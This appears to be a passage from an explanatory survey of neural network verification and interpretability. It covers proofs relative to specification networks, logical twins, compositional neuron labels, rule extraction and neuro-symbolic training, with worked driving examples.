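NESAL can also exclude unrealistic images. A verifier that searches all possible inputs tends to return noise, but a specification can be limited to inputs that an autoencoder rebuilds with a small error. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild ordinary photographs usually does badly on anything else. When Xie and colleagues checked a property of digit classifiers without an autoencoder, none of the counterexamples they looked at resembled a digit. With an autoencoder, they could show counterexamples that looked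 more like real data, though they printed only two.

### The NESAL experiments

Xie and colleagues built a verifier for NESAL on top of an existing tool, Marabou, and ran it on 2,200 tasks with handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The networks were tiny, with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons, and most of the images had to shrink to 16 by 16 pixels or less. There were three kinds of property:

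| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g detects class c, f outputs c | counterexamples, one timeout | proofs for all networks |
| If the image is realistic and f outputs c, f is confident | counterexamples | counterexamples |
| f and g give nearly the same outputs | counterexamples | counterexamples |

The verifier reached an answer almost every time, but only the 50 tasks in the top right cell ended in a proof. The many counterexamples are unsurprising, because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy these properties. *Vehicle* (2024), which presents a specification language for programs that contain networks, notes that networks often fail to learn a property from data alone and recommends using the property during training as well.

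Each of the 50 proofs covers every possible input, including noise, and it would be surprising if two separately trained networks agreed so widely. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the traffic-sign images made the property easier to satisfy. Another possible explanation is that a specification network never outputs "yes", which would make the if-then statement true whatever f does. Xie and colleagues do not report how accurate their specification networks were, but an engineer can rule out this explanation by using the solver to find one realistic image on which g outputs "yes".

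These experiments also do not show whether the method works at a useful scale. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods, including this one, cannot handle large inputs and networks. The faster tools in VNN-COMP might do better, but the competition's file format could not describe a property of several networks at once until a new version was released in 2026. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues had complained in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that the field treated such language issues as secondary.

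### What a proof relative to another network is worth

Suppose a verifier has proved that f stops the car whenever g detects a pedestrian. If f drives on in a scene with a pedestrian, g must have missed that pedestrian too. Therefore

share of pedestrian scenes where f drives on ≤ share of pedestrian scenes that g misses.

If g misses two pedestrians in a thousand, f drives on for at most two in a thousand. The proof turns g's measured miss rate into an upper limit on how often f drives on, so the guarantee about real pedestrians is only as reliable as the test that measured g.

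An engineer could get a similar figure by testing f directly. The proof saves work when one carefully tested specification network serves many others, for example if a regulator maintains g and every carmaker has to prove its own f against it, or if a carmaker retrains f every month. Installing g in the car and connecting it to the brakes would give the same guarantee without a proof.

A weak specification network makes the proof easier. The fewer pedestrians g detects, the fewer images f has to handle correctly, so a carmaker that chooses its own g has an incentive to choose a bad one. The proof will also succeed if f and g both miss people in the dark, which may happen if both learned from daylight photographs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture.

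A counterexample, where g outputs "yes" and f does not stop, is also ambiguous because g may be the one that is wrong. Someone has to look at the image to decide, and if the image is noise, there may be no right answer.

Some of the VNN-COMP instances use a second network to describe the inputs instead. In one set, the network being verified uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A second network, the generator, produces these images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two values for changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then work with ranges of those four numbers, and several tools solved all 60 instances. The proofs hold for the images that the generator can produce, but those images may not include what a real camera records in fog.

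### The case for narrower properties

Properties much less ambitious than "stop for pedestrians" are still worth proving. In *Logic and Neural Networks*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Belle, Benedikt and colleagues name local robustness and fairness as two that matter. A fairness specification might require a network to give the same answer to two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which can be stated without defining a creditworthy person. Belle and colleagues argue that such proofs would increase people's trust in networks, but concede that existing methods do not yet scale to very deep ones.

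The case is strongest where the inputs are measurements. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks to VNN-COMP that estimate how long an aircraft part will last from its sensor readings. Engineers can write specifications for these directly, such as "if these readings lie in this range, the estimate must lie in that one". Aviation authorities demand strong evidence before they approve such software. Seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. Other instances are about whether a drone's controller always returns it to a stable state, or whether a network that plans the flow of electricity stays within the grid's limits. The winner solved all 80 drone instances and 68 of the 69 main-track electricity instances.

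A car also has parts like these. If one network detects pedestrians and another decides how hard to brake from distance and speed, an engineer can write the braking network's specification in metres and metres per second, and current tools have a fair chance of proving that the network meets it. The proof would cover the braking decision for every distance and speed in the stated range, provided that the first network had detected the pedestrian.

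## Describing what the network computes

A proof that a braking network meets its specification does not describe what the network computes. The minimum length of such a description depends on the concepts and logical connectives it may use.

A neuron with eleven inputs, each on (1) or off (0), that fires when at least six are on has 12 parameters: eleven weights of 1 and a bias of −6. If it is described by an "or" of terms, each of which joins conditions on single inputs with "and", the shortest formula has 462 terms. For any pattern with exactly six inputs on, some term must be true. That term must require all six of those inputs to be on. If it left one out, it would still be true with that input off, when only five are on and the neuron does not fire. The term is therefore false for every other pattern with exactly six inputs on, so each of the 462 ways to choose six inputs from eleven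 needs its own term. The neuron can also be described by the condition that every group of six inputs contains at least one that is on, but writing this as an "and" of "or" clauses takes 462 clauses, one for each group.

Naming intermediate results makes the description much shorter. "At least k of the first n inputs are on" is true exactly when at least k of the first n − 1 are on, or when input n is on and at least k − 1 of the first n − 1 are. For k = 6 and n = 11, 36 such definitions are enough. If the vocabulary includes counting, the phrase "at least 6 of 11" is enough.

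Researchers who extract rules from networks have for decades used "M-of-N" rules, which hold when at least M of N conditions are true. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces these rules to Towell and Shavlik in 1993. Towell and Shavlik's method groups a neuron's weights by size, replaces the weights in each group with their average, removes the groups that matter little and retrains the network. Once the weights within a group are equal, only the number of inputs that are on in that group matters, so a rule can simply count them. For a neuron with eleven very different weights, the shortest exact description may be the weighted sum itself.

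### Exact translation into logic

Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, suits networks because its connectives add numbers and cut off the result. A truth value can be any number from 0 to 1, and the two basic connectives are

¬a = 1 − a and a ⊕ b = min(1, a + b).

The symbol ⊕ is a kind of "or". For the scene with 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.3 for a red light, it gives 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the larger-value "or" and 0.58 for the probabilistic one. A matching "and" is a ⊙ b = max(0, a + b − 1). The value of a ↔ b is 1 − |a − b|, so a ↔ b is fully true only when a = b.

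The small network that checks whether two inputs are equal translates exactly into a very short logical formula that a person can read. For inputs between 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂, since x₁ + (1 − x₂) − 1 = x₁ − x₂. The other neuron computes x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁, and the output joins the two with ⊕. The result is |x₁ − x₂|, which is the truth value of ¬(x₁ ↔ x₂), or "x₁ and x₂ differ".

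Most networks do not translate as directly, because their weights are not whole numbers. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that the formulas of this logic express exactly those continuous functions from [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] that consist of linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. No formula in X alone can therefore have the value X/3, but adding variables and side conditions makes it possible to express this value. If Z is a new variable and Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z ↔ X must be fully true, then Z is a third of X, except when X is 1. In that case any Z from 1/3 upwards satisfies the condition, because ⊕ caps the sum at 1. To exclude values above 1/3, a second condition keeps Z at or below a constant C, and a third, C ↔ ¬(C ⊕ C), forces C to be 1/3.

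*A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) uses this device to translate whole networks into "logical twins", sets of formulas whose truth values match a network's outputs on every input. The networks take inputs between 0 and 1, use ReLU in the hidden layers, and limit the final output to the same range as the inputs.

Truth values cannot exceed 1 but the outputs of hidden neurons can, so the construction first rescales those outputs. For a neuron whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output M is its bias plus its positive weights, or 0 if that sum is negative. The construction divides the neuron's weights and bias by M, and multiplies the next layer's weights on that neuron's output by M. In an example from Preto and Finger, the hidden neurons compute ReLU(4/3 x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1/2), and the output neuron adds 1/2 to their sum.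 M is 4/3 for the first hidden neuron and 3/2 for the second. For x₁ = 1/8 and x₂ = 1/2, the original hidden neurons give 0 and 1/8, so the output is 5/8. After rescaling they give 0 and 1/12, and the output is 3/2 × 1/12 + 1/2, which is again 5/8.

Each neuron then gets a small set of formulas, with extra variables for its fractional weights. Formulas of the form H ↔ X link the neurons by making the output H of one equal to the input X of the next. Naming intermediate results keeps the twin short, as it did with the 36 definitions for "at least 6 of 11". Preto and Finger proved that the twin's size and the time needed to write it grow at most polynomially with the network's size, measured as the number of digits needed to write the network down.

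Two older methods have no such guarantee. One divides the input space into regions where the network is linear and lists a linear formula for each. There can be a separate region for every on-off combination of the neurons. The other, by Zhang and Bölcskei, replaces a hidden neuron whose value can reach 7.5, for example, with eight neurons that each cover one unit of its range. The number of extra neurons can multiply from layer to layer.

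### What the twin is good for

Preto and Finger compared the methods on randomly generated networks. With up to 20 neurons in each of five hidden layers, the new method was faster than the Zhang and Bölcskei approach and produced smaller formulas. For the largest networks they tried, with 500 neurons in ten hidden layers, it took less than five seconds on average. The networks were untrained, but this probably has little effect on the size of the formulas, since the construction handles every neuron the same way regardless of its weights. The software also replaces each weight with a nearby fraction of limited size. It therefore translates a close copy of the network, and a proof about the copy would have to account for the difference, as with the rounding errors discussed earlier.

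The twin can be used for proof because a solver only has to search its formulas for a counterexample, as it does with NESAL's equations. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for Łukasiewicz logic too, so the translation does not make the hard cases easy, but it does let solvers built for this logic work on networks. Preto and Finger had already expressed robustness in this form using larger twins, and a smaller twin gives the solver less to process. The new experiments measure only the size of the formulas and the time taken to write them, so they do not show that proofs get faster.

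A person gains much less from the twin. The twin of a 500-neuron network has a group of formulas for every neuron, each restating that neuron's weights in another notation, so anyone who could not understand the weights will not understand the twin. Preto and Finger acknowledge that large formulas may be unreadable. They suggest that the older list of regions, although longer, may offer a different way to interpret a network because it does not copy the network's layout. For the equality network, the list has two entries: the output is x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger, and x₂ − x₁ when x₂ is larger.

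### Measuring an approximate description

A description that people can read usually has to be approximate, so it needs a score for how well it fits. For single neurons in image networks, the usual score is intersection over union, or IoU. If A is the set of image locations where the neuron fires and B is the set where the description is true,

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations, people have marked 80 locations as "pedestrian", and 60 locations are in both sets. The union has 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 locations, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. Now suppose "cyclist" covers 30 locations not marked "pedestrian", and the neuron fires at 25 of them. The description "pedestrian or cyclist" shares 85 locations with the neuron, and the union has 125, so the IoU rises to 85/125 = 0.68.

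Both false alarms and misses lower the score. A latent that fires on seven of ten S-words and nothing else has an IoU of only 0.7 with "starts with S", so the score reflects the misses that feature absorption causes. But it doesn't show whether false alarms or misses lowered it. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore recommend reporting other measures alongside it, including the share of the described area where the neuron fires (60/80 for "pedestrian" in the example) and the share of the neuron's firing that the description covers (60/100).

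### Logical labels for neurons

Network Dissection, a method introduced in 2017, labels each neuron with the single concept that has the highest IoU. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the method to formulas built with "and", "or" and "not". The paper studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes, using photographs in which people had marked 1,105 concepts such as objects, parts and colours.

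There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the program uses beam search. It scores each concept on its own, keeps the ten best, extends each with every other concept, and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this until the formulas reach a set length.

Longer labels can match a neuron's activity more closely. The best single-concept label for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. Across all the neurons, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

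Even an IoU of 0.099 is low. If the neuron's area and the label's area are equally large, only about 18% of each overlaps the other. The score is low partly because of the convention for deciding when a neuron fires. Mu and Andreas counted only the strongest 0.5% of each neuron's activations, so a concept that covers 5% of all image locations cannot score above 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, even if the neuron never fires outside it. La Rosa and colleagues add that networks also use weaker activations in their decisions. They divide a neuron's activations into ranges and find a label for each range. They also warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially.

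Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful neurons had the label "cradle or autobus or fire escape", which looks like a random list. The photographs showed that the neuron detected vertical rails, a concept that nobody had marked in the data.

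A neuron can fit its label well and still compute a poor predicate for the task. Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Some of its neurons had short labels such as "the first sentence contains 'man' and the second does not", which is a crude sign of a contradiction. The better a label fitted a neuron, the less accurate this network tended to be on inputs that activated the neuron (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene network, the correlation was 0.31. Judging how two sentences relate takes more than checking which words occur, so a neuron that closely fits a short formula about word occurrence has probably learned a shortcut.

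### Finding the best label

Beam search can miss the best formula, because that formula may begin with a concept that scores poorly alone. With 1,198 concepts, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives a way to identify the best one without computing the IoU of each.

The method uses counts to set limits on a formula's IoU. If concept A covers 30 of a neuron's locations and concept B covers 20, then "A or B" covers at least 30 and at most 50. If A and B never occur in the same place, it covers exactly 50. From such counts, the program calculates the highest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. If that is lower than the IoU some other formula is certain to reach, the program discards the partial formula and all its extensions, so the formula left at the end is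 the best one.

On data where concepts often overlap, beam search failed to find the best label for 9% of the neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, all image networks that earlier work had studied. The search that guarantees the best label took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly the same as plain beam search.

Sometimes the beam search label and the best label use the same concepts but join them differently. For one neuron, beam search gave "(table or sink) and white" (IoU 0.036), while the best label was "(white and table) or sink" (IoU 0.040). For another, the labels were "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room" and "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". These have the same IoU because no photograph shows a ball pit in a dining room. La Rosa and Gilpin criticise the first label because it implies that the neuron does not fire for ball pits in dining rooms, which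 the data cannot confirm. The same objection applies to the second label, which implies that the neuron does fire for them.

The gains in fit were small. Among neurons where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. The new labels are already the best possible for the given concepts, label length and activation cut-off, so raising the scores further would require changing one of these rather than improving the search.

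### Testing a label on new images

A label can also fit the data that produced it but fail on other data. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests each label on new images, which a text-to-image model generates from the label. It runs these images through the network and uses AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to score how well the neuron's activation separates them from ordinary photographs.

Output neurons provide a check on the test, because their correct labels are known. Correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random ones between 0.44 and 0.49. For hidden neurons near the end of the network ResNet-50, two labelling methods scored 0.95 and 0.96, while a third, MILAN, scored 0.44. MILAN often produces vague labels such as "white areas", which are hard to turn into a picture, so the test may be somewhat unfair to it. Scores were generally lower for neurons in earlier layers.

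The test shows whether the things in the label activate the neuron, but not what else activates it. The label "bullring" would probably score well for the sports-ground neuron, although it leaves out nearly everything the neuron detects. That omission would lower the label's IoU, so the two measures work best together.

### Extracting rules from a whole network

Labels for single neurons, even taken together, don't describe how the network reaches its answer. Rule extraction tries to produce a set of if-then rules for the whole network. Some methods collect the network's answers to many inputs and train a decision tree to imitate them, without examining the network's internals. Others derive the rules from the weights and activations.

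NeuroLogic, the method of Geng and colleagues, is one of those that examine the neurons inside the network. For each class, such as the digit 3, it finds neurons that are active for at least 95% of that class's examples and are not shared with other classes. It then finds the neurons in the preceding layer that contribute most to these, and gives each one the cut-off that best separates the class from all the others. "This neuron is above its cut-off" becomes a predicate. NeuroLogic then runs the training examples through the network and records every combination of true and false predicates that occurs. Each combination is a conjunction, and the rule for the class joins these conjunctions with "or".

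On a classic data set of 150 iris flowers, this gave one short rule for each of the three species, and the rules made the same numbers of right and wrong classifications as the network. On larger problems, the rules were longer and less accurate:

| Network | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of rules | Conjunctions per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, four layers of 256 neurons | 97.64% | 89.38% | about 1,636 |
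| ResNet-50, photographs in 1,000 classes | 76.13% | 71.27% | about 236 |

These figures compare both the network and the rules with the correct labels, whereas fidelity compares the rules with the network. But they still limit how high fidelity can be. The network's accuracy on the digits is 8.26 percentage points higher than that of the rules, so the two must disagree on at least 8.26% of the test images. For ResNet-50, they must disagree on at least 4.86%. Some of the disagreement comes from images that the rules leave unclassified, because the program classifies an image only when it matches the rules of exactly one class.

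The digit rules are also too long to read. The training set has about 6,000 images of each digit, so each rule has one conjunction for every three or four images and is closer to a list of cases than to a general rule. ResNet-50 has fewer conjunctions per class, but about 236,000 in total across its 1,000 classes.

Geng and colleagues named each predicate by covering up parts of the photographs to find the regions it depends on, then looking at those regions. This produced rules such as "nose and ears and legs → English springer", which covered all 892 springer images they checked. The names make the rules readable but change which images the rules apply to. Read literally, the springer rule is true of almost any dog. The predicates must be more specific than their names, or the network could not tell a springer from a poodle. One predicate responded to windows and doors in pictures of churches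 and to windscreens in pictures of rubbish trucks.

### Networks trained to be read as rules

Another option is to build a network whose weights are already the parts of a rule. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses one layer of "and" neurons followed by a layer of "or" neurons. Each weight of an "and" neuron lies between −1 and 1. A weight of 1 means that the neuron requires the input to be true, −1 that it requires the input to be false, and 0 that the input doesn't matter. Values in between express how likely the neuron is to have the requirement.

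An "and" neuron for "drive on" would have weights of −1 for both pedestrian and red light. If p is the probability of a pedestrian and r is the probability of a red light, the neuron's output is (1 − p)(1 − r). If the two are independent, this is the probability that neither is present.

Gradient descent can train these weights because they vary continuously, and a penalty on their total size favours short rules. After training, the program rounds the weights one at a time to 0, 1 or −1, choosing the value that gives the lower loss, and removes any that are not needed. Weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy" might become 1, −1 and 0, which means "a ball that is not green". The network then consists of the rules themselves, plus some remaining probabilities and soft cut-offs, so there is no separate description that could be unfaithful.

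Perreault and colleagues compared their network with RRL, an earlier design that also learns rules but gives each rule a numerical weight and adds up the weights. The table shows F1 scores in per cent, with the average number of rules and of conditions per rule:

| Task | Rule network: F1 | Rule network: rules | RRL: F1 | RRL: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has X won at tic-tac-toe? | 100 | 8 rules of 3 | 100 | 314 rules of 2 |
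| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9 rules of 6 | 99.5 | 462 rules of 2 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 98.1 | 7 rules of 2 | 98.9 | 35 rules of 1 |
| Income from census data | 65.4 | 69 rules of 23 | 80.3 | 2,855 rules of 4 |
| Balance scale | 53.8 | 72 rules of 5 | 78.8 | 169 rules of 1 |

The eight tic-tac-toe rules are the three rows, three columns and two diagonals, which is how a person would define a win. On the chess and kidney tasks, the short rules lose less than one point. On the census and balance-scale tasks, they lose 15 and 25 points, and the census rules are still long.

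Some errors are much easier to notice in readable rules than in an ordinary network. Perreault and colleagues merged the networks from several training runs and obtained four rules that correctly classify all 400 people in the kidney data. One rule assigns kidney disease to everyone with diabetes. A doctor would know that this is false in general, although no patient in the data contradicts it. Perreault and colleagues present the rules as suggestions for experts to investigate.

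In all of these tasks, the inputs are named features, such as haemoglobin level or the contents of a square. A camera supplies only pixels, and we have no short rule that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of 273 studies, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano report the same difference in rules extracted from networks. Short rule lists and small decision trees often agree closely with the network on tables of named features, but for images the rules either become very long or cover only a small part of the network's behaviour.

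### How fidelity depends on length

The neuron that fires for at least 6 of 11 inputs shows how the trade-off arises. Suppose the description may use only "and" and "or", and a reader will not accept 462 terms. A shorter formula can look at fewer inputs and check whether most of those are on. The table gives the share of the 2,048 possible inputs on which each such formula agrees with the neuron:

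| Formula | Terms | Agreement with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 is on | 1 | 62% |
| At least 2 of the first 3 | 3 | 69% |
| At least 3 of the first 5 | 10 | 75% |
| At least 4 of the first 7 | 35 | 81% |
| At least 5 of the first 9 | 126 | 88% |
| At least 6 of all 11 | 462 | 100% |

Each gain of about six or seven points requires roughly three to four times as many terms, and the last twelve points require 336 more. There may be better formulas of the same length, but every exact formula needs all 462 terms.

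Length is only a rough guide to how easy a description is to understand. RRL's kidney rules average about one condition each, so each is easy to read, but to predict the answer for a patient, the reader has to add up the weights of all the rules that apply. The rule network's conditions are longer, but a single rule that applies usually determines the answer. The number of terms also doesn't measure how clear the words are. For example, "white areas" is very short but vague.

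### Whether people can use the descriptions

The best way to test whether people understand a description would be to have them use it to predict the network's output on new inputs, including ones the network gets wrong. Little of this research does so. Stan and colleagues found that the field has few studies with human subjects and no common way of evaluating explanations.

Existing studies often don't test whether a label helps people predict anything. In one that Kopf and colleagues describe, people saw images that activated a neuron strongly or weakly and chose the best of several labels, which shows only which label they prefer. More commonly, people describe the images that activate a neuron most, and researchers compare their descriptions with the automatic label. Kopf and colleagues object that this ignores the rest of the neuron's behaviour, which is also a weakness of naming a latent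 from its strongest inputs.

Mu and Andreas came closer to testing whether their labels were useful. They used the labels to choose words and image patches linked to particular neurons, and could predictably change the network's answers by inserting them into inputs. The labels therefore contained usable information, at least for the people who had developed the method. In the self-driving car study, a readout in human concepts corrected a driver's belief that the car was braking for a traffic cone. Neither result shows how well an engineer or a safety inspector could use 1,636 conjunctions, or even ten.

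### Whether the trade-off is a law

Stan and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Her claim is about how well a readable model can perform, and the tic-tac-toe and kidney results support it for those tasks. A similar reply to the trade-off between fidelity and length is that a description is long because its vocabulary lacks the right concept.

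There is good evidence that adding one concept to the vocabulary can make a description both shorter and more accurate. The 462 terms are no longer needed once the vocabulary includes counting. "Vertical rails" would have been shorter than "cradle or autobus or fire escape", and probably a better fit. In the balance-scale task, the scale tips towards the side where weight times distance is greater. Perreault and colleagues note that their network could express this only by listing all 625 cases, because it has "and", "or" and "not" but no multiplication.

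A new concept helps describe a network only if the reader understands it. Someone could define the word "glorp" to mean "whatever makes neuron 106 fire". The one-word description "glorp" would then have an IoU of 1 but explain nothing. So the vocabulary has to consist of concepts that people already have or can learn without studying the network.

With any fixed vocabulary, most predicates have no short description. Eleven on-off inputs allow 2²⁰⁴⁸ predicates, but there are fewer than 2²⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 2,000 bits (about 250 characters of ordinary text), so fewer than one predicate in 2⁴⁸ can have a description that short. A different vocabulary changes which predicates are easy to describe but not how many. The trade-off is therefore unavoidable across all predicates taken together, but trained networks learn only a tiny and unusual selection of them. The practical question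 is how often the predicates they learn match concepts that people have.

Mu and Andreas judged that most of the neurons they inspected had learned something meaningful, but even the best available labels fit poorly. Nobody has separated how much missing concepts and the activation cut-off each contribute to this poor fit. An engineer can test for a missing concept by looking at the inputs on which the description and the network disagree. If a pedestrian detector also fires for shop mannequins and statues, "human shape" is a better description than "pedestrian or mannequin or statue", and it also suggests that the detector may fire for scarecrows. If the inputs in disagreement share nothing that a person can name, a new word will not help, and the engineer has to accept a longer or less faithful description.

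## Building a hybrid of network and rules

Engineers who cannot get a short, faithful description out of a trained network can write the rules down first, and leave to the network only the predicates that nobody can define in pixels. In the car, a network would estimate how likely it is that there is a pedestrian or a red light, and a symbolic component would apply the traffic rule to those estimates. There are several ways to connect the two. They differ mainly in when the rules take effect, which determines what they can guarantee:

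| Design | What the rules do | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | Raise the loss when outputs break them | None after training | Computing the penalty and choosing its weight |
| Output layer | Remove forbidden combinations of outputs | Every answer obeys the rules | A circuit that can become very large |
| Neural predicates | Derive an answer from the network's outputs | The answer follows from the outputs and the rules | Exact inference on every example |
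| Propose and check | Accept or reject a finished output | Every accepted output passes the check | Wasted attempts, and sometimes no answer |

### Rules as a training penalty

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that if the traffic light is green (G) and the road is clear (C), the car moves forward (F), or (G ∧ C) → F. Suppose a network assigns a scene probabilities of 0.9 for green, 0.8 for clear and 0.3 for forward. The rule forbids one of the eight outcomes, "green, clear, not forward". If the three outputs are independent, that outcome has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, which leaves a total of 0.496 for the seven outcomes that obey the rule.

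The semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, is the negative logarithm of the probability of obeying the rule. For a rule K and outputs p₁, …, pₙ,

L_sem = −ln Σ (product of pᵢ for each true atom and 1 − pᵢ for each false one),

where the sum runs over all outcomes that satisfy K. In the example, it is −ln 0.496, or about 0.70. It would be zero if the network were certain to obey the rule. Training then minimises the usual loss plus w · L_sem, where the engineer chooses the weight w.

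Gradient descent lowers this penalty by changing all three outputs. The penalty's derivative is −1.45 for "forward", 1.13 for "green" and 1.27 for "clear", so a training step raises the first and lowers the other two. The rule shows that the outputs conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Without labels to show that, a network can satisfy the rule perfectly by never reporting a green light.

The penalty needs no label, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images. Take the rule that a picture belongs to exactly one of three classes. Outputs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have a semantic loss of 0.76, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have a loss of 0.20, whichever class gets the 0.9. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the network to favour one class strongly. With 100 labelled handwritten digits and thousands of unlabelled ones, Xu and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. On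 pictures of clothing, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 86.7%.

Little of the gain on digits depends on logic. A simpler penalty on uncertain outputs, with no formula, reached 96.3% in the same experiment. The semantic loss has a clearer advantage for complicated rules, such as "these road segments form a path", because Xu and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to extend the simpler penalty to them. When all the clothing pictures had labels, the semantic loss made no difference, since the network could already learn to assign one class to each picture.

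### Fuzzy truth values

We can compute a penalty faster by treating the outputs as fuzzy degrees of truth. In Łukasiewicz logic, "green and clear" is true to degree 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, and the whole rule is true to degree 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. The penalty could then be the shortfall from 1, which is 0.4. A program can compute this in one pass through the formula, without considering the eight outcomes.

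The degree of truth depends on how the engineer writes the rule. If the engineer states the rule twice and joins the copies with "and", the logical meaning doesn't change, but the degree of truth falls from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The semantic loss stays at 0.70 because the same outcomes obey the rule. Xu and colleagues proved that any two logically equivalent formulas have the same semantic loss.

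The choice of connectives also determines which outputs receive a training signal. If "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and "if A then B" means "not A, or B", the rule's degree of truth is max(1 − 0.8, 0.3) = 0.3. This value comes from the "forward" output alone, so small changes to "green" or "clear" don't affect it, and the network learns nothing about them from this scene.

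Sometimes a fuzzy version of a rule gives a network no training signal. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of "exactly one class", and one of them always had the value 1. This can happen in Łukasiewicz logic when a network's class probabilities add up to 1. The value of "at least one class" is their sum, which is 1. The value of "not both class 1 and class 2" is 2 − p₁ − p₂, capped at 1, and it is always 1 because p₁ + p₂ is never more than 1. The same holds for every other pair of classes, so the whole formula is fully true even when the network gives every class the same probability.

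### Rules as an output layer

A penalty stops acting when training ends. To guarantee that a network obeys a rule in use, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that gives forbidden outcomes a probability of zero. For an input x and an outcome y,

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x),

where q is the network's own distribution, c(y) is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 if it does not, and Z(x) is the total probability of the outcomes that obey. In the driving example, Z is 0.496:

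| Green | Clear | Forward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.216 | 0.435 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.504 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.054 | 0.109 |
| yes | no | no | 0.126 | 0.254 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| no | yes | no | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| no | no | yes | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| no | no | no | 0.014 | 0.028 |

The probability of "forward" rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.496, or about 0.605, while "green" falls from 0.9 to 0.80 and "clear" from 0.8 to 0.60. The most probable outcome, previously the forbidden one, is now "green, clear, forward".

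This answer satisfies the rule but may not match the actual road. Suppose the light is red and the network has misclassified it as green. Without the layer, a car that needs a probability above 0.5 to move would have stayed still. With the layer, it drives through the red light without breaking the rule, which doesn't cover what to do when the light is not green. Bortolotti and colleagues paraphrase the rule as meaning that the car "can" move forward, but the formula requires it to. The stronger formula F ↔ (G ∧ C) would also forbid driving at a red light. It leaves four outcomes with a total probability of 0.412, so "forward" has a probability of 0.216/0.412, or 0.52. The car would still go, because the network classifies the light as green.

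Training through the layer also puts less pressure on the network to satisfy the rule by itself than ordinary training does. The loss for the correct outcome is −ln(q/Z) = −ln q + ln Z, where −ln q is the ordinary loss and ln Z is the semantic loss with its sign reversed. If an engineer later removes the layer to save time, the network may break the rule more often than expected.

### What the guarantee adds in practice

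Ahmed and colleagues compared the penalty and the layer on the same base networks. In one task, the network finds the shortest path through a small grid with missing connections. In another, it predicts how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. The third task is to find the cheapest route across a map from the video game Warcraft. An answer is valid if it forms a real path or a complete ranking, and right if every part of it is correct. All figures are percentages:

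| Task | | No rule | Semantic loss | Semantic loss with entropy term | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | valid | 7.0 | 75.2 | 91.6 | 100 |
| | right | 5.6 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 37.6 |
| Sushi ranking | valid | 2.7 | 69.8 | 96.0 | 100 |
| | right | 1.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| Warcraft route | valid | 56.9 | 61.2 | – | 100 |
| | right | 55.0 | 59.4 | – | 78.2 |

The entropy term discourages the network from spreading its probability over many outcomes. When it is added to the penalty, nearly all outputs on two tasks are valid, but 4% of the rankings still break the rule, and nobody can predict which ones.

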